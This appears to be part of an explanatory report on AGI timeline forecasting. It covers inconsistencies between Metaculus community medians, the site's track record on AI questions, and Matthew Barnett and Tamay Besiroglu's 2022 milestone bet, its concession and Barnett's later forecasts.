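Without news, a median should tend to move later. The medians instead fell between 2021 and 2023, which could be because forecasters saw evidence that AI was progressing faster than they had expected, because they made mistakes, or because different people were forecasting. A long fall doesn't prove that the forecasts were incoherent, since several surprises in a row can each justify an earlier date. Yudkowsky was right about the direction, as the weak question's median moved from 2033 in April 2022 to April 2027 in August 2025. But anyone who expected that median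 to keep falling after March 2023 would have been wrong about the next three years.

### Medians that do not fit together

A third Metaculus question asks how many months will pass between the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In late 2022 its median was about ten months, while the general question's median was eleven years later than the weak question's. Forum users found this baffling. A superintelligent system should be able to do what the general question requires, so general AI should arrive no later than superintelligence.

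One reply was that the questions have different criteria. The model car requirement could explain some of the difference between the forecasts, because a superintelligent program might exist for a while before anybody gave it a suitable robot. But it's hard to believe that this would take a decade.

The difference between the median dates for weak and general AI also need not equal the median gap between their arrivals. For example, a forecaster might consider three futures equally likely: weak AI arrives in 2026 and general AI in 2036, weak AI in 2027 and general AI in 2028, or weak AI in 2035 and general AI in 2036. The median dates are 2027 and 2036, nine years apart, but the median gap is one year. These forecasts are coherent, even though the medians look contradictory.

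| Date | From weak median to general median | Median wait from weak AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | about 11 years | about 10 months |
| 30 October 2025 | about 68 months | 32.8 months |
| Between July and October 2026 | about 38 months | 28.1 months |

The mismatch has shrunk a lot, so most of it was probably an error that the community slowly corrected. The questions also have different forecasters. In the latest reading, about 1,900 people had forecast on the general question and only 357 on the wait for superintelligence. The Metaculus user who predicted movement in both directions said such inconsistencies were common, because unpaid volunteers rarely have time to revisit thousands of questions. At one point the community gave a 4% chance that AGI had already been developed.

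### How much trust the forecasts deserve

One forum critic argued that nobody has shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, especially for an invention with no record of similar events from which to estimate a base rate. Another user replied that on topics they knew little about, they would still trust Metaculus over a Twitter feed or a newspaper opinion piece. These positions are compatible, since Metaculus could be more reliable than those sources and still forecast AGI poorly.

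The site's early record on AI was weak. A forum user compiled its Brier scores, which measure the squared difference between a probability and what happened, so lower is better. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25. One year before resolution, the community prediction scored 0.145 across 334 questions on all subjects, but 0.254 on the 13 about AI. The "Metaculus prediction", a separate forecast calculated by the site, scored 0.107 on the same 13. Thirteen questions are too few to support firm conclusions, and good scores on yes-or-no questions a year ahead wouldn't show that forecasters can predict the date of AGI decades ahead.

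Some AI questions also had very few forecasters. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* covers 259 questions from two parts of the site. A quarter of the way through its life, the typical question had 39 predictions in one part and 12 in the other. The AGI questions now have far more forecasters, so it is harder for a few people to move the median, but a mistake that most forecasters share would still distort it.

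Epoch AI's staff took the forecasts seriously despite these problems. In their review of AI timelines, they weighted five judgement-based forecasts by how likely they thought each source was to be well calibrated. Metaculus received 0.23 out of a total of 1, second to the 0.40 given to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records. The other weights were 0.17 for the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, 0.12 for Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky and 0.08 for a survey of AI researchers. These weights are the staff's opinions, not the results of an accuracy test. The staff also warned that the sources forecast slightly different things. Samotsvety, for example, was forecasting a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts.

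More recent evidence suggests that careful forecasters can underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of forecasting world events, underestimated AI more than AI experts did. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-class mathematics problem around 2054, but AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

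The Metaculus community's own forecast on its general question followed a similar pattern. The median moved two years later in the year to February 2026, then three years earlier before December. Members may have been slow to react, or they may have been following the written criteria and waiting for progress in robotics.

Underestimating progress on benchmarks doesn't prove that a date for AGI is too late. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect high scores and still have long timelines because they think the scores are weak evidence of general intelligence. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, and his disagreement with the forecaster Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, is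 largely about how strong that evidence is.

The community prediction is most useful as a rough summary of what interested people believe, and it should come with its range. In the reading from the second half of 2026, the middle half of the general question's distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. This gives planners reasonable grounds to prepare for both ends of that range, but much less reason to rely on the median being right to within a year or two.

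## Barnett's bet and his change of view

Barnett's own forecast also got earlier in these years. In a 2021 LessWrong essay, he found it hard to see how AI could transform the world within 50 years, and gave three reasons he thought other forecasters were neglecting.

### Three reasons for long timelines

The first was deployment lag. Most technologies take decades to go from a first working version to wide use, and Barnett expected the same of AI. Critics replied that an AI able to do a whole human job would be more like a skilled immigrant than a new machine. It could start work within weeks, and its developers could send copies over the internet. This argument works for office jobs, but driving and cooking need physical equipment that somebody has to build.

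Barnett also thought people overestimated how general AI was. In the 1950s and 1960s, many researchers thought a program that mastered chess would quickly lead to programs that could do everything else. He suspected people were making the same mistake about language models, and couldn't see how a descendant of GPT-3 would ever manage a corporation. One commenter replied that the same reasoning, applied to evolution, would imply that humans can't manage corporations either, since nothing in their ancestral environment trained them for it. Barnett later said he would completely rewrite this part of the essay.

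His third reason was regulation, which had made nuclear power slow and expensive to build. The main reply was that governments can regulate products more easily than research, so a laboratory could develop a very powerful system before regulators had anything to inspect. Two years later, Barnett still considered regulation an underrated reason.

Another commenter objected that all three of the essay's arguments also apply to smartphones and reusable rockets, and that none of them produces the number 50. The commenter accepted that the arguments should push a forecast later, but by something like five years. This criticism is fair, because Barnett had given reasons to add time to a forecast without saying how much time each should add.

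### The April 2022 bet

In April 2022 a LessWrong user put the chance at over 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and urged the leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, called this strongly overstated. Tamay Besiroglu was a fellow AI forecaster who later helped run Epoch AI. The two offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven things would happen by a deadline:

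- AI scores above 80% on every one of the subjects in MMLU, the exam set that Barnett's Metaculus question also uses.
- A laboratory trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion to rent.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, without a calculator.
- AI scores above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, with one attempt at each.
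- AI earns a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).
- A robot washes dishes and puts them away, reliably, without breaking any and at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for 1 January 2026, and 3:1 odds in their favour for 1 January 2030. Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against their $500 on the 2026 date, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 date.

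Barnett said at once that he thought the chance of losing the 2030 bet was above 50%. The bet would still make money on average if the chance of winning, *p*, was above 25%, because the average result is 1,500*p* − 500(1 − *p*) dollars. At a 40% chance of winning, the pair would lose more often than not but make $300 on average.

The odds also made the bet a poor test of the claim it was meant to address. Helm-Burger's side only made sense for somebody who gave at least a 75% chance to two or more milestones. The original poster had given a little over 30% to a much more dramatic event, so could refuse the bet without being inconsistent. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, and that anyone who thought AGI might be imminent should expect several of them first. He said he would be baffled if AGI arrived while robots still couldn't wash dishes. A critic disagreed, because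 an AI could take over every country on Earth through a computer without needing to handle dishes.

The payout also gave people little reason to take the bet. Those who expected a catastrophe by 2030 would have little use for winnings that year. Even someone certain to win and survive would earn only $500 on a $1,500 stake, a 33% return over almost eight years, or just under 4% a year. Several commenters preferred the terms of the economist Bryan Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, in which the sceptic pays first and gets the money back with a profit if the world still exists. For these reasons, the small number of takers is weak evidence of how many people believed in short timelines.

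Barnett and Besiroglu had nevertheless taken on more risk than they seem to have realised, since they would lose if any two of the seven milestones happened. Suppose each milestone had only a 25% chance of happening by 2026, independently of the others. The chance of none happening is 0.75⁷, or 13%, and the chance of exactly one is 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶, or 31%. Barnett and Besiroglu would then win 44% of the time, which is a losing bet at even odds. Their actual chances were better than this because the milestones were not independent: general progress in AI makes most of them more likely together. If all seven could only happen together or not at all, the pair would win 75% of the time.

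### Second thoughts about the milestones

The first bad news for Barnett came within three months, from the MATH test. Google's Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematics, scored over 50%, up from a previous best published score of 6.9%. Barnett cut his estimated chance of winning to about 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet. By those estimates, both bets now had an expected value of zero for him at the agreed odds.

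Barnett insisted that he had mostly learned about the test. He had relied on descriptions of MATH as a difficult set of competition problems, but when he downloaded it, he found that many questions only required putting numbers into a formula. The 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model, and nobody had trained a larger model for the test. Barnett moved his median for AGI earlier by only "a few years".

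One of his opponents thought Barnett should also have revised his opinion of language models, because if a better-trained model could suddenly do half the test, they had much more ability than earlier results had shown. The opponent offered a second bet on a harder test than MATH, and Barnett declined. The opponent had the better argument, and Barnett came to a very similar view after trying ChatGPT a few months later.

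In March 2023 Barnett went through the milestones again and was "quite shocked" at his own reasoning. Random guessing earns 25% on MMLU, and the trend pointed to scores above 90% within a few years. The computing used for the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and would grow 128-fold in another three and a half years at that rate. About 80% of the MATH problems looked routine to him, and a model that solved all of those would need only half of the rest to reach 90%.

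APPS had a different flaw, since DeepMind had shown in its work on the programming system AlphaCode that wrong programs could sometimes pass all the checks. Barnett also thought he had been given an exaggerated idea of how hard it is to win an IMO gold medal. He had wanted the Tesla milestone to require roughly human-level driving but hadn't worked out what that meant in miles, and most drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime. The dishwashing robot was the only milestone he still defended.

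### The concession and what happened next

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, although he didn't think he had lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but he doubted that it had passed 80% in all 57 subjects. He still expected to lose, and thought that if he did win it would be on a technicality. People had also begun to declare victory early. One had pointed to a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer, and Barnett explained that the $1 billion in the bet had to be spent on training one model. He paid both takers, one of whom promised to spend the money on equipment for AI safety research.

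Besiroglu held out until 23 December 2023, then paid too. He later launched Mechanize with Ege Erdil. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed them, described the company as "dedicated to automating all work".

Both men conceded long before the bet was actually lost, but they were right to expect it.

| Milestone | By 1 January 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, every subject | Not shown | Not shown |
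| $1 billion or 10³⁰-operation training run | Not confirmed | Plausible for cost, not confirmed |
| MATH | Met, 2024 | |
| APPS, competition level | No clear public score | Probably within reach, no clear public score |
| IMO gold medal | Met, July 2025 | |
| Dishwashing robot | Not met | Not shown under the rules |
| Tesla | Not shown | Not shown |

In May 2024 Google reported 91.1% on MATH for a version of Gemini specialised in mathematics. The bet excluded results from models that had seen the test problems in training, and a commenter soon pointed to a study in which models did worse on altered versions of the MATH questions. Another commenter replied that changing the numbers often makes a problem harder for people as well as machines. The dispute mattered much less after July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new IMO problems, enough for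 gold. The systems could not have memorised these problems, which had not been published before. Two milestones had now been met, with more than five months left in the bet.

The other five milestones look better for Barnett than he suggested in his retrospective. Outside estimates put the largest known training runs of 2025 at around half a billion dollars. That figure could be higher at the cloud rental prices the bet uses, but no known run came close to 10³⁰ operations. Errors in MMLU's virology answers may make the MMLU milestone impossible to reach. Robotics companies have released videos of machines loading and unloading dishwashers, but the bet doesn't accept videos without failure rates. For the self-driving milestone, Tesla would have to publish how often a human needs to intervene, including when the driver stepped in before anything happened. Barnett was too hard on himself about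 several individual milestones, and his real mistake was betting against every pair of them at once.

### The December 2022 update

On 5 December 2022, three months before he conceded the bet, Barnett posted *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, 2022). He complained mildly that people had come to see him as "a long AI timelines guy" and gave six reasons why he no longer was one.

**Reasoning in language models.** Barnett had thought a language model would struggle with long chains of reasoning, because one wrong step can spoil everything after it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 50 steps without a mistake only 8% of the time. That rises to 61% if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and to 95% at 99.9%, so modest gains in reliability remove most of the difficulty. Using ChatGPT convinced Barnett that the problem was about as hard as summarising a document, which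 models were already getting better at. He now realised that he had got incoherent replies from GPT-3 because he was bad at writing prompts, and he didn't think ChatGPT had major new abilities. He also regretted not trusting his own earlier forecasting model, which had predicted human-level language models by 2030.

Barnett had built a model to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, and its median was 2037. He was not very confident in the model or its inputs, but he trusted it more than his intuition, which had suggested much later dates.

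Barnett had thought more about the possibility that AI would soon help build better AI. He gave no figure for how much this mattered.

Barnett had underestimated how much models improve when trained with more computing power, and how quickly large companies might raise their training budgets to between $10 billion and $100 billion. He was unsure that budgets would reach that level within ten years, but felt he could no longer dismiss the possibility.

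Barnett also shortened his timelines because nearly everyone he followed was doing so, apart from those who already expected AI within 5 to 15 years and a few holdouts such as Robin Hanson. He allowed for a bandwagon effect but still thought the shift should count. This is the weakest of his six reasons, since many of those people had been looking at the same new models and reading each other's posts. Their shift adds evidence only if some of them knew things he didn't.

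Barnett had expected government regulation to delay transformative AI by about 20 years, and now expected a delay of 3 to 10. In the comments he put the chance of "draconian" controls, which would cut the computing available to the biggest developers by over 99%, at more than 10%. Someone else calculated that a 100% tax on AI chips would cause a delay of only a few months, because the effective computing available for AI was doubling more than once a year. Barnett asked for the source of that rate. The two positions are compatible if computing doubles every year. Doubling the price of chips would then set developers back by about a year at most, while a 99% cut in computing would set them back by 6.6 years, in the middle of Barnett's range.

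A commenter raised the more serious objection that rules against using AI in the economy might delay its effects on growth for years without delaying the date at which it becomes dangerous. A laboratory could have the dangerous system while most businesses were still waiting for permission to use AI. Barnett had already written in his post that AI could be dangerous well before the event he was forecasting.

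### A median of 2047 and a mode of 2035

Barnett defined the arrival of transformative AI (TAI) as the first year in which gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, grows by more than 30%, "or an event of comparable significance". He measured growth from the previous peak to exclude recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and it then rose to 98 in a year, that 40% growth wouldn't count, because output would still be below its earlier peak. At 30% a year, the world economy would double in under three years, compared with about 23 years at its recent growth rate of about 3%.

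Barnett's median date for TAI was 2047, but his mode, the single most likely date, was around 2035. The median was later because he allowed for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he and others were "fundamentally wrong about all of this stuff". If none of these applied, he would bet weakly on TAI before 2039.

Suppose, for example, that there are nine equally likely futures. In three of them nothing goes wrong and TAI arrives in 2035. In five others, delays push it to 2038, 2047, 2055, 2065 and 2080. In the last it never arrives. The most likely date is 2035, which occurs in three futures, but the median is 2047. Changing 2080 to 2200 would not affect either number.

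Barnett thought there was a good chance that TAI would arrive in the 2030s, so quoting only his median would wrongly suggest that he was relaxed about that decade.

### What losing the bet should have changed

After Barnett conceded, a commenter told him that 2047 was now far too late. The commenter argued that the bet was meant to test the claim that AI would become extremely dangerous between 2025 and 2029, and that since Barnett had lost almost three years early, it was rational for him to start believing it.

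Barnett replied that people meant different things by AGI. If it meant AI that would "score very highly on college exams", his median had moved from about 2030 to 2025 in the previous two years. If it meant AI that would "radically transform the human condition", his median had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

He also said he still held his basic view that impressive software could exist for a long time before it transformed human life, because of regulation or setbacks such as a war. He had already made a similar point when he took the bets in April 2022. He wrote then that there was a "huge gap" between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI having a large effect on the economy, and that he had chosen benchmarks because people with very different views of the future could all accept them.

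The commenter was right that the loss was evidence for short timelines, but overestimated its strength. Suppose someone gives short timelines a 30% chance, and thinks the probability of two milestones both being met in time is 95% if timelines are short and 60% if they are long. Seeing both met raises the probability of short timelines to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.42), or about 40%, which is a real change but far from proof. A much larger update would require believing that the milestones were very unlikely if timelines were long, and Barnett had never believed that.

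His median date for radical change came forward by 23 years, compared with 5 years for the exam. Good exam results alone can't explain the larger shift, which depended heavily on his new opinions about scaling and regulation.

### Barnett's later forecasts

In February 2023 Barnett published the method behind his forecasting model. The method uses the gap between a language model's predictions of each token (a word or piece of a word) and the best possible predictions, which researchers can measure. The smaller this gap, the more text an ideal judge has to read to tell the model's writing from a person's. The judge needs about 46 tokens to go from even odds to 99:1 if each token gives 0.1 units of evidence on a logarithmic scale, and about 4,600 if each gives 0.001 units.

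Published scaling laws relate the gap between model and human text to the amount of computing used in training. Barnett could therefore estimate how much computing it would take to train a model to write paper-length scientific text indistinguishable from a human's, and then project when developers could afford it. He treated the result as a rough upper limit, since a model might do valuable work before reaching that point. The method also assumes that a model that can imitate long human texts can do the work people do, which is much more plausible for writing papers than for repairing a roof.

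Barnett's most recent detailed timeline seems to be from March 2025, in Epoch AI's podcast episode *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025). He and Erdil, who both worked at Epoch AI at the time, compared forecasts, and Barnett now had the shorter timelines. Erdil's median for economic growth above 5% a year, sustained for a couple of years, was about 35 years away, while Barnett's was 10 to 15. Barnett thought the abilities needed for 30% growth were also 10 to 15 years away, perhaps less, but that the growth itself was about 20 years away or slightly more. That puts it in 2045 or a little later, almost exactly what he had said in December 2022.

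Barnett's median date for growth above 30% was later than his median date for the abilities because he was only 70% to 80% sure that growth would pass 30% even if AI could do everything as well as people and ran cheaply. At 75%, the chance of such growth can't reach one half until the chance of having the abilities reaches two thirds, which happens some years after the median date for the abilities.

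He was still more cautious than Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was talking about AI at the level of Nobel laureates by 2026 or 2027. Barnett expected most of the economic value to come from ordinary work that nearly everyone can do. He had recently tried to get OpenAI's Operator to do routine tasks on his computer and had watched it read the same page again and again. For physical work, he suggested testing whether a robot can put together IKEA furniture, which is similar to a test in his 2020 Metaculus question.
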